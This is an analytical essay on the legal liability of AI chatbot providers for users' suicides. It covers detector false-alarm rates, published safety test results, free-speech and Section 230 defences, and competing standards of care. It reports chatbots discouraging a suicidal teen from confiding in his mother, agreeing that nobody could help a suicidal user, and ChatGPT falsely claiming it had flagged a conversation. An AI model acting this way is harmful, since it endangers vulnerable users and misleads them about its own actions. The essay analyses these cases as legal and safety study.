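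Because few users show signs of suicidal intent, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector checks every user once a week, catches 90 percent of the 1.2 million who show such signs, and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would produce about 1.08 million correct flags and 8 million false ones, so only about 12 percent of its flags would be right.

A stricter threshold would make the detector's flags more accurate, but it would miss more people at risk. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of users not at risk and caught 60 percent of those at risk, about 47 percent of its flags would be correct, and it would miss 480,000 people at risk.

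A user can be correctly flagged as at risk and still be unlikely to die by suicide. Altman's estimate of 1,500 deaths a week is about one in 800 of the 1.2 million users at risk. Many of the others may still need help, but a provider cannot tell from a flag alone which users will attempt suicide.

### Why repeated flags are not independent evidence

If each flag were independent evidence, a second one would make it much more likely that a user was at risk. Of the 1.2 million users at risk, the original detector would flag 972,000 two weeks in a row, assuming they remained at risk. It would wrongly flag only about 80,000 others twice, so 92 percent of the users with two flags would be at risk.

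But the same harmless habit can trigger the detector every week. A novelist whose main character is suicidal will keep writing about suicide, and so will a student nurse or a volunteer on a crisis line. Suppose there are 2 million such users and the detector flags them as often as people at risk, while its overall rate of false alarms stays at 1 percent. The results then look very different:

| Weeks in a row with a flag | Share at risk if flags are independent | Share at risk if 2 million users repeatedly trigger false flags |
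|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 92% | 37% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 37% |

A second flag is useful because it rules out most of the people whom the detector flagged by chance. Further flags of the same kind add almost nothing, because the detector cannot distinguish a novelist writing a dark scene from someone in danger. The provider then needs different evidence, such as a photograph of an injury, a first-person account of an attempt, or the judgement of a person who has read the conversation. It can also help if the flags become more frequent, since a crisis is more likely than a steady hobby to cause this, although a novelist may have reached a difficult chapter.

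The detector may also miss a user every week if they only hint at suicide, so months without a flag do not prove that the user was safe.

### How chatbots respond to people at risk

A provider can also know from its own tests how its chatbot tends to respond to users in danger. In October 2025 OpenAI ran more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm through two versions of GPT-5. The August version followed the company's guidelines in 77 percent of them and the October version in 91 percent. Clinicians comparing 630 responses found 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, the model in the Raines' case. OpenAI chose hard examples, so the October version's 9 percent failure rate doesn't mean ChatGPT failed 9 percent of suicidal users.

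In December 2025 Anthropic published results from three kinds of test, all run without the standing instructions its app gives Claude. The first used single messages, and the second used longer conversations. In the third, newer Claude models continued real conversations that users had shared, some of which older models had handled badly.

| Test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: difficult conversations | GPT-5, August 2025: 77% | GPT-5, October 2025: 91% |
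| Anthropic: single messages showing clear risk | Claude Opus 4.1: 97.2% | Claude Opus 4.5: 98.6% |
| Anthropic: conversations with several exchanges | Claude Opus 4.1: 56% | Claude Opus 4.5: 86% |
| Anthropic: continuing a real conversation | Claude Opus 4.1: 36% | Claude Opus 4.5: 91% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two companies, but they show that a provider cannot rely on testing single messages. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to almost all single messages but failed in nearly half of the longer conversations. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 4.5 model responded appropriately 78 percent of the time in those conversations and 73 percent of the time when continuing a real one. A company with results like these has general knowledge of a weakness, and a family could use them to argue that the company should have delayed the model's release or added other safeguards.

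Anthropic's models refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests on subjects such as suicide prevention research. This weakens the argument that a chatbot can be safe only if it also refuses legitimate requests from people such as nurses and novelists, at least when the request is a single clear message.

Clinicians sometimes disagree about what a good response is. The experts who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, and Platformer found little agreement on what developers should do when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm. A provider can cite this disagreement to defend a response that some experts would have chosen, but it is less useful for defending an extreme reply, such as one that discourages a teenager from confiding in his mother.

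Outside testers have reached mixed conclusions. The MIT Media Lab found that GPT-5 had improved significantly in conversations that imitated mental health crises. Common Sense Media (2026), a child-safety group, reported in March that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm and held firm when they pushed back. Claude did not hold firm in Nepal and colleagues' tests, but those used a newer model without the app's safeguards. Common Sense Media still advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because Claude could not reliably judge when to give information, listen or refer them elsewhere.

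The group was harsher about OpenAI's version for teenagers. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that extensive testing found failures in five key areas. This was a year after OpenAI published its improved scores, so a company's progress on its own tests may not persuade a jury that the product was reasonably safe.

### Evidence that chatbots help

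Reasonable care also depends on what users would lose if a provider restricted its chatbot, including emotional support. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, cites a survey in which 14 percent of American adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. It also cites a British government survey in which about a third of respondents had used one for emotional support in the past year.

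These figures measure demand, not benefit. Better evidence comes from people who describe what happened afterwards, like the respondents in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* who went on to seek help. Another example is Brooks, who broke free with help from Google's Gemini after about three weeks of delusions that he blames on ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). A rule requiring every chatbot to end such conversations might have prevented some of the harm but also removed the help.

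Accounts like these cannot show how often chatbots help, because people who died cannot answer a survey and those who recovered might have done so anyway. JCOTS found little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, although it considered the extreme cases serious enough to justify legislation. Nobody yet knows whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to. A jury can decide a family's claim without answering that question, because a provider could remove replies that encourage secrecy while keeping the benefits of a sympathetic conversation.

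### What one flag supports, and what weeks of flags support

A company can have reason to know of a danger even if it is not certain, as long as it is probable enough to act on. The more burdensome the action, the more probable the danger should have to be. For example, a driver slows down for a small chance that a child will run into the road, but would not swerve into a wall.

In the invented example, a user flagged once has a 12 percent chance of having shown signs of suicidal intent. That is enough to justify displaying a helpline, asking the user directly about their safety and being more cautious with information about suicide methods. It would not justify closing the account or calling the police, since about seven out of eight flagged users would not be at risk.

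A single flag would rarely justify having a person read the conversation either. The detector flags about 9 million users a week, and at five minutes per user a provider would need around 19,000 full-time reviewers. If it reviewed only users with flags in two successive weeks, it would need about 5,500, and more than a third of those users would be at risk. That would still be expensive, and staff would read the private conversations of about 1.7 million people who were not at risk. A provider could reduce both the expense and the intrusion on privacy by reviewing only accounts with high scores or more than one kind of warning sign.

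Providers can also use software to help review conversations. OpenAI describes AI judges that examine its models' mistakes across millions of conversations, quote the evidence and assess the effect on the user. A provider that can do this to improve its models will find it harder to claim that nobody could have looked for users its chatbot was harming.

Weeks of flags therefore give a provider reason to know that an account needs review, even if they do not prove that the user is suicidal. Once the provider has read the conversation, it can no longer rely on the detector's error rate, and if it chooses not to read it, a family can argue that it should be held responsible for what a brief review would have revealed. According to the Raines, a reviewer would have found a 16-year-old describing suicide attempts and sending photographs of his injuries, which could not be mistaken for research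 for a novel. The 38 flags in *Gavalas* should also be judged more by what the son had written to trigger them than by their number.

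## Free speech and Section 230 as defences

A provider that had reason to know a user was in danger may still have two defences that gun shops and pharmacies can rarely use. It can argue that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot wrote, or that Section 230, a federal statute, gives it immunity. It may also rely on the terms of use its users accepted.

### Why a conversation raises a free-speech question

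A chatbot's words, unlike a bullet, do harm through what they mean to the reader. If ChatGPT told Adam Raine that it was wise not to confide in his mother, the advice could hurt him only because he understood and followed it. A court that makes OpenAI pay damages for such advice is therefore penalising speech for its content. The First Amendment restricts only the government, but the US Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that it also limits the damages courts can award in private suits.

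Character Technologies relied on this principle in *Garcia*, arguing that its chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive, even though a chatbot has no rights of its own. As AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains, the company then argued that the whole suit had to fail because the output did not belong to an unprotected category such as incitement.

Incitement is a very narrow category. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Few families could prove this. They generally accuse providers of carelessness, not of wanting users to die, and suicide is no longer a crime. If courts required incitement, even strong evidence that a provider could foresee a death would not be enough.

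### Magazines, songs and a manual for murder

Courts have often protected publishers whose readers or listeners came to harm. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), a 14-year-old boy died after trying a dangerous sexual practice described in a magazine. A jury found that the article had incited him, but the Fifth Circuit reversed because the article did not urge readers to try the practice and repeatedly warned them against it.

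The closest California precedent in a provider's favour is *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their 19-year-old son's suicide. A state appeals court held that the First Amendment barred their claims. It distinguished *Weirum*, the radio contest case, because the station had urged particular listeners on in real time. That distinction could help families, since a chatbot answers one person's messages as they arrive.

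In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three students killed in a Kentucky school shooting sued companies behind video games, a film and websites that the 14-year-old killer had used. The Sixth Circuit held that the companies could not have foreseen the shooting and owed the victims no duty. It relied on Kentucky tort law, but warned that liability for the ideas in these works would also raise serious First Amendment problems.

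In all three cases, the defendants offered the same material to a large audience and knew nothing about the person who later caused or suffered harm. A provider may know a great deal about the user, and its chatbot writes each reply for that user.

*Rice v. Paladin Press* (1997) reached the opposite result. A contract killer had used instructions from a manual called *Hit Man* to murder a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The Fourth Circuit let the victims' relatives sue Paladin, the publisher, for aiding the murders, reasoning that detailed instructions for a crime differ from abstract advocacy. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the manual, and the court suggested that the First Amendment might protect a publisher that merely foresaw such use. Families can therefore cite *Rice* against the claim that all method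 information is protected speech, but they would still have to explain why a provider whose rules prohibited such information should be liable without intent.

### What *Garcia* decided about speech

In May 2025 Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted part of Character Technologies' argument. She held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, much as a court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve.

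However, she was not persuaded that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared it to video games and social media, which receive First Amendment protection, without explaining how it was similarly expressive. She drew on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett suggested that an algorithm carries out a human choice when it removes posts that the platform's owners have decided to exclude, but might not if they leave an AI to work out which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second example, and said she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

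Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project announced that the outputs "are not protected speech", but the ruling did not go that far. Goldman imagined that the defence lawyers would take "at this stage" to mean they could try again at summary judgment. The free-speech group FIRE wanted an appeals court to intervene sooner, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that early rulings on a new medium can become the default for decades. The case settled before Conway returned to the question.

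Garcia argued that the chatbot's output could not be protected without human intention behind it, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. This argument is hard to reconcile with users' right to receive information. If a state prohibited chatbots from criticising its governor, users would lose access to political ideas even though no person had written the replies.

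Her fallback argument is more promising. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) reports that she also contended the harmful outputs would be unprotected even if they were speech. Courts regularly award damages for fraud, defamation and bad medical advice without asking whether the defendant incited anyone. A judge could therefore accept that a chatbot's replies are speech and still let a family sue.

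### *Starbuck v. Google* and the OpenAI cases

Defamation law shows that the First Amendment can limit liability without ruling it out. The activist Robert Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools generated false claims that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss his suit, *Starbuck v. Google* (Adams, 2026).

Adams did not decide whether a chatbot's output is speech or whether Section 230 applies. Google assumed for its motion that AI output "can be defamatory", and argued only that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication to other people, damages or actual malice. Under the First Amendment rule from *Sullivan*, a public figure proves actual malice by showing that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A plaintiff suing a company must eventually prove that state of mind in the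 people responsible for the publication.

Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements he is suing over. Adams held that these letters might show that the people responsible knew of the problem and did nothing. She did not know exactly what the letters said, but a Delaware court need only decide at this stage whether a claim could possibly succeed. She was even willing to accept, for now, Google AI's alleged admission that Google had deliberately engineered it to be biased. Such an admission is poor evidence, because chatbots can make false claims about themselves, as ChatGPT did when it said it had flagged Allan Brooks's conversation.

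After discovery, a plaintiff needs much more evidence. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a case over a false statement about a radio host, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to Adams, the evidence showed that users saw disclaimers, and nothing showed that anyone at OpenAI could have known this output would probably be false.

A court could adapt the actual-malice rule to suicide cases by requiring a family to prove that the provider knew of, or recklessly disregarded, a serious danger to the particular user. That would protect providers from liability for an isolated bad reply. The Raines could still rely on the 377 flags, but they would have to connect those flags to people at OpenAI. No court has adopted such a rule, and it would be harder for families to meet than ordinary negligence.

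No court appears to have decided the First Amendment question in the OpenAI suits over suicide or violence, though the parties dispute it in the Florida State University suit. A ruling in the coordinated California cases may take time. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that the litigation could last for years and that lawyers expected at least 50 suits in total.

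### Advice to one person in crisis

Families can argue that a chatbot talking to a suicidal user is more like a counsellor than a publisher. A therapist who told a suicidal patient to hide a plan from his parents could not defeat a malpractice suit by citing *Herceg*. In *Weirum*, the California Supreme Court gave little attention to the radio station's free-speech defence, saying that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

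When Massachusetts prosecuted Michelle Carter for urging Conrad Roy to resume his suicide attempt, its highest court rejected her free-speech defence. The court treated her words as part of a crime against one vulnerable person she knew well, which is different from publishing an opinion about suicide.

The strongest reply is that these comparisons depend on facts missing from the chatbot cases. Solicitation requires intent, and a careless company does not intend a user's death. A therapist's duty comes from a professional relationship, which a provider can deny having with its users. The First Amendment can also protect speech aimed at one person. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a man had posed online as a suicidal nurse and encouraged people to kill themselves. Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide because it covered too much protected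 speech. A provider can argue that its unintended statements should receive at least as much protection as his deliberate ones.

But the Minnesota court upheld the ban on assisting suicide, which could include giving someone instructions. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category, but it accepted that malpractice suits are a traditional form of regulation. Neither decision settles whether a family can recover for careless advice from an unlicensed chatbot.

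The provider's free-speech defence is most convincing when a family relies on a few discouraging sentences, because a jury might punish an unpopular opinion about suicide. It is much less convincing when the family says the provider ignored weeks of flags, because a court can require a company to review an account without deciding which ideas its chatbot may express. In the social media cases, Judge Kuhl likewise let the negligence claim proceed despite the First Amendment because it concerned the platforms' design. However, a remedy that requires the chatbot to say something different would still raise a free-speech question.

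### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, mainly to protect websites from liability for what their users post. It says that an online service is not "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Reason gives the example of a defamatory post on Facebook, for which its author is responsible and Meta is not.

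Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. OpenAI's own system creates the text of ChatGPT's replies, so OpenAI probably fits this definition. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, takes the same view. In Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, he says that a company is entitled to immunity only if it did not contribute to the content.

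The best counter-argument is that a model draws on text written by other people and responds to a user's prompt. Courts have protected search engines, which also process other people's words. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's automated extract from a web page placed a man's name next to words about a child sex offence in an unrelated case. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune because the words came from someone else. A provider could argue that its model does the same thing in a more complicated way.

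Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* answers this "remix" argument by citing law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has encountered, so on the provider's theory hardly anyone would be the author of anything. The immunity argument is strongest when a chatbot quotes a web page almost word for word and very weak when the chatbot comments on a boy's relationship with his mother, since no website supplied those comments. The Daily Journal found that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to text written by generative AI.

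Two rulings in March 2026 over fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook suggest that Section 230 immunity may depend on whether a platform's AI helped write the content. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court in *Bouck* rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because its AI had allegedly contributed to the wording. In *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs focused on how Meta's algorithm promoted the advertisements, Meta kept its immunity. The *Bouck* plaintiffs later lost on other grounds.

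Section 230 may also fail as a defence when the claim concerns a company's own conduct. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) criticises a unanimous ruling by Massachusetts's highest court, which let the state sue Meta over Instagram's allegedly harmful design and misleading safety claims. A family that accuses a chatbot provider of ignoring flags could make an argument similar to the state's.

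Character Technologies did not claim Section 230 immunity in *Garcia*, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI reportedly included it among its defences to the Raines' suit in November 2025, but defendants often list every available defence at that stage to avoid losing it. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), from Munger, Tolles & Olson, a law firm that defends technology companies, describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity to generative AI, at least on motions to dismiss.

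The two federal defences are also hard to combine. A provider that wants First Amendment protection for its own expression has reason to present the chatbot's replies as the product of its editorial choices, but Section 230 requires it to attribute them to someone else. It can reduce the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive speech, as Character Technologies did.

### Terms of use, misuse and age limits

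OpenAI also argues that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions, as Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, prohibited bypassing safeguards or using the service for self-harm, and stated that people used it at their own risk.

These terms probably give OpenAI limited protection as a contract. California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. Even an adult's waiver does not cover gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from reasonable care. The California Supreme Court established that limit in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), after a disabled 14-year-old whose mother had signed a release drowned at a city camp. A seller also usually cannot use a contract to escape strict liability for injuries from a defective product. A waiver is therefore most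 useful against an ordinary negligence claim involving an adult such as Zane Shamblin, and is no use against victims of a shooting, who never agreed to the terms.

Misuse is a separate defence that does not depend on a valid contract. But a maker must expect foreseeable misuse. OpenAI wrote rules for how ChatGPT should respond to users who talk about suicide, so it plainly expected some to do so. The defence is stronger if a user deceived the chatbot to get around a safeguard that would otherwise have worked. Even then, a jury might only reduce the damages, and would want to know how easy the safeguard was to get around.

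The age limit has similar weaknesses. OpenAI can hardly say it did not expect teenagers to use its app, given the age rating it claimed. If Adam lacked his parents' permission, OpenAI can argue that he broke a rule designed to protect him. His parents can reply that OpenAI did not check for permission, and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age.

### California's AB 316

A provider might also argue that its model produced a harmful reply on its own, so no person or company was responsible. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

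The law does not make providers automatically liable, because they can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI could not defend a reply by saying that ChatGPT decided to write it, but it could argue that reasonable testing would not have revealed the risk of such a reply. A company may therefore be able to use much of the same evidence about a model's unpredictability to argue that the harm was not foreseeable. A family could answer that a company that knows its model is unpredictable has more reason to monitor it.

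AB 316 may not apply to older cases. California courts presume that a new statute does not change the legal consequences of past conduct, and Adam died more than eight months before this one took effect. His parents could argue that the statute only governs which defences a company can raise at trials held after that date. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, so his father does not face this difficulty.

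## Which standard of care should govern general-purpose assistants

If a family's suit survives the free-speech and Section 230 defences, the court must decide what standard to hold the provider to. Some scholars and legislators favour strict liability for defective chatbots, while others think providers owe competent adults almost no duty of care.

### Strict liability for a defective product

The law professor Catherine Sharkey makes one of the best-known cases for treating AI as a product in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She argues that courts should ask whether the reasons for strict liability apply to software, rather than whether software is tangible. Her main reason is mass production. Everyone who opens ChatGPT gets the same underlying system, so one flaw can harm a huge number of people. A model that a developer has adapted to one law firm's documents is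 more like a service. Sharkey would also consider who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For a chatbot, that is usually the provider, since a user cannot test it in thousands of long conversations.

Sharkey also argues that lawsuits produce information. Some of a drug's dangers appear only after approval, when a larger and more varied population takes it than in the trials. Lawsuits help uncover these dangers and give the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for them. She would combine lawsuits over AI with safety review before release, as American law does for medicines.

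Sharkey's more recent paper with Abraham, *Untangling AI Liability* (February 2026), takes a less uniform approach. It argues that different uses of AI and different harms need different rules, and that treating all AI as a product would often be unworkable. This approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant because the same person may use it for calculations in the afternoon and confide in it at night.

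The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), a bill Senator Richard Durbin introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI nationwide. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. The last ground is a form of strict liability. In a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill's supporters say it would stop companies from putting a fast launch ahead of safety.

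The bill is less generous to families than its strict liability clause suggests, because someone who alleges a defective design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. California does not require that proof. But the bill would presume that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18, stop providers from using their terms of service to waive a user's rights, and apply to new suits over harm that occurred before it became law.

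Bexis (2025), writing on a blog by lawyers who defend drug companies, objects that the bill states as fact that chatbots played a role in teenagers' deaths, although no court had found a provider liable. This is a fair criticism of the bill's preamble, but it doesn't show that the proposed rules are wrong.

### Negligence with a rule for malfunctions

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should remain the main standard. He objects to making developers liable for every harm their models help cause. Suppose a lawyer truthfully tells a chatbot that he is researching AI liability, and discusses how it might answer a depressed person. The lawyer later uses something he learned to end his own life. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would, or should, hold the developer liable, because that would discourage companies from offering a useful research tool.

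The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that negligence law cannot deal with behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because a court cannot name a precaution that the company should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that the company could have decided not to release the model. Courts already accept that selling a drug can be negligent if the drug is too dangerous for anyone to use.

But he accepts that carelessness can be expensive to prove even when a chatbot has plainly gone wrong. He therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", which extends *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule that lets jurors infer carelessness from an accident that ordinarily would not happen without it. If a family shows that a model encouraged a user to die by suicide, for example, the jury could find the developer careless without expert testimony or internal documents. A more aggressive version would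 make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care.

Ramakrishnan suggests that a malfunction could be defined as behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, that violates clear safety expectations, or that contradicts the developer's specific intentions. The last definition would help the Raines, since OpenAI's rules prohibited encouraging self-harm. Geistfeld, in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, criticises the Restatement (Third) for defining malfunctions as departures from the maker's intended design. That definition fits a cracked bottle better than a chatbot, because nobody writes a chatbot's replies in advance.

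The doctrine would be valuable because independent experts are scarce. Many people who test advanced models used to work for the companies that make them, or depend on those companies for access. But it would do little for a family who complains that nobody reviewed weeks of flags. The chatbot's replies might have been harmless, so the family would still need evidence of how the company handled the flags.

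Causation can also be hard to prove. If a company skipped a safety test, the family must show that the test would have led to a safer chatbot. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement when a careless act raised the risk of a particular kind of accident and an accident of that kind then happened.

He is open to strict product liability for the most egregious behaviour, but worries that it would focus jurors on the wrong things. Under California's instruction on design defects, jurors consider an alternative design. Much of a model's behaviour emerges from automated training, so developers do not design it the way engineers design a brake. The real failure may be that the company tested too little, which jurors can consider more directly under negligence.

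### A duty based on specific knowledge

A narrower standard would require a provider to act only when it has reason to know that a particular user is in danger. It would treat the provider like the pawn shop that received Janet Delana's phone call, or the pharmacy that had Heidi Happel's allergy on file. Lior proposes a version that begins with flagged accounts.

This standard is attractive because the provider knows whom it must protect and can leave everyone else alone. The provider also cannot argue that the danger was unforeseeable. But the standard does not help a user whose distress the software failed to detect, even if the software was badly designed.

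### A professional or fiduciary standard

Law professors Bryan Choi, in *AI Malpractice* (2024), and Chinmayi Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), have suggested holding AI developers to a professional standard modelled on medical malpractice. This standard would apply to the people who build the model and would not require ChatGPT to act like a doctor. A jury would ask whether competent developers would have released GPT-4o after the testing it received. According to Ramakrishnan, Choi objects that product liability can lead courts to examine the finished system and neglect the human work behind it.

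A professional standard has an advantage where experts disagree, as clinicians do about how a chatbot should respond to suicidal thoughts, because malpractice law often accepts any approach that a respectable part of the profession follows. But AI developers have no licensing body, and a handful of companies would largely determine what counts as normal practice. If none of them tested long conversations properly, the standard might excuse them all. Ordinary negligence avoids this problem. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, although few other owners supplied them, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

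A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put someone else's interests ahead of their own. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describes a conflict that this standard would address. Makers of AI companions depend on long conversations, which keep users engaged and provide data for improving the product. A fiduciary could not prolong a conversation with a distressed teenager to benefit its business. However, a duty of loyalty seems excessive when someone wants a recipe, and loyalty to a user does not protect a stranger whom the user threatens. Lior notes that a related proposal, to treat technology companies as "information fiduciaries", has not been widely adopted.

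### What chatbot statutes already require

Legislatures can also specify what a provider must do. The best-known examples are California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, and a New York law that took effect in November 2025.

| | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbots it covers | Those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions | Those designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters |
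| What it requires for suicide risk | A published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services |
| Reminders | For known minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | For all users, at the start and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human |
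| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation | Only the state's attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |

A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT might fall under California's law because it remembers users, imitates human conversation and can keep a relationship going for months. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, but many people also use ChatGPT for other purposes. OpenAI has a better argument in New York, which exempts systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI can say that it built ChatGPT to help with tasks, even if some users confide in it.

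Defining companion chatbots by their marketing could miss cases like that of Adam Raine, who started using ChatGPT for homework. JCOTS concluded that the distinction between companion and general-purpose chatbots is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the technology and design features they share. But if every rule for companions applied to every chatbot, a spreadsheet assistant would have to regularly remind an accountant that it is not human. A legislature could avoid both problems by making some duties depend on how a person is using the chatbot.

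In 2026 more than 30 states considered almost 100 chatbot bills, and 16 states had passed legislation by the end of July. Most of these laws concern emotional dependence, self-harm or delusional thinking, and ten include special rules for minors. JCOTS partly attributes the focus on children to a White House order that discouraged burdensome state AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS recommended that Virginia adopt rules that protect all users from extreme harm and target design features rather than content.

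Proposals still differ greatly on the right to sue. A Michigan bill would let minors harmed by companion chatbots seek punitive damages, while a Florida bill proposed up to $10,000 per violation for minors and their guardians. California's and New York's laws on the most advanced AI models clearly cover companies like OpenAI, but they are meant to prevent catastrophes, not to govern how a chatbot treats a person in distress.

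Lawmakers must also decide whether following the rules should protect a provider from lawsuits. SB 243 gives no such protection, because its duties add to those under other laws. Under the U.S. Senate bill, a chatbot that violated a safety rule would automatically count as defective, while compliance would only be evidence in the provider's favour. With a full safe harbour, companies would know exactly what they must do and have less incentive to refuse harmless requests. But if it required only referrals to crisis services, it might protect a provider whose chatbot gave out a helpline number and then discouraged the user from calling, a contradiction similar to one the Raines allege.

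Congress has not settled the standard of care. PolicyRisk lists the *AI LEAD Act* only as introduced, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a similar bill, has no recorded action after February 2026. Another federal proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would impose a duty to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it.

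### Little or no duty toward competent adults

Those who favour a minimal duty of care can compare chatbot providers to ordinary shops. The Restatement (Third) observes that it would be troubling to let juries routinely decide whether a shop had screened its customers properly. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether buyers have valid licences. A chatbot provider has far more customers than a shop, and most of them want information they could lawfully find in a library.

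Fear of liability can also make advice worse. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which Ramakrishnan quotes, compare a good assistant to a friend with a doctor's knowledge who speaks frankly about a person's situation. A company that must pay damages whenever an adult misuses accurate advice has reason to offer much less of it.

Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* replies that providers can foresee that people will ask about their health and act on the answers. It cites a study in which fewer than 1 percent of models' answers to medical questions in 2025 included a warning. The argument from autonomy is also weaker if the chatbot has clouded the user's judgement. Allan Brooks, for example, was an adult when he experienced weeks of delusion, for which he blames ChatGPT.

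### Four users under six standards

These invented cases show where the standards lead to different results. In each case, the user later dies by suicide, and the family can prove that a different response would probably have prevented the death.

- Ana, an adult, asks one factual question about a medicine. She says nothing about herself and receives an accurate answer.
- Ben, 35, says near the end of a long conversation that he intends to die. The chatbot gives him a crisis number but then agrees that nobody can help him.
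- Cara is 15, and the provider knows her age. Its software flags her messages for self-harm several times a week for two months. The chatbot responds kindly and gives her a crisis number, but no employee reads the conversations.
- Dev, 24, tells the chatbot only that he is sleeping badly. His mother writes to the provider, identifies his account and describes his recent suicide attempt. She receives an automatic reply and nobody checks the account.

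The statutory row assumes a law like SB 243 that covers the chatbot and includes a safe harbour. The professional row uses the standard for developers.

| Standard | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Unlikely to be liable | Probably liable | Probably liable if a safer design would respond to repeated flags | Unlikely to be liable |
| Negligence with a malfunction rule | Not liable | Probably liable | Probably liable | Probably liable |
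| Specific knowledge | Not liable | Depends on whether the software detected his statement | Liable | Liable |
| Professional standard | Not liable | Probably liable if competent developers test long conversations | Probably liable | Unclear, as no settled practice exists |
| Statutory duties with a safe harbour | Not liable | Unclear, as he received both a referral and a harmful reply | Not liable if the provider gave the required referrals and reminders | Not liable |
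| Little duty to adults | Not liable | Not liable | The exception does not apply to a child | Not liable |

All six standards would probably protect the provider in Ana's case. Most would make it liable for Cara's death. The safe harbour would excuse it, but only because the law did not require anyone to respond to the flags.

In Ben's case, some people think a terrible reply is enough for liability, while others also want earlier evidence that he was at risk. The malfunction rule would help his family most, because they could rely on the reply without showing that anyone at the company knew about him.

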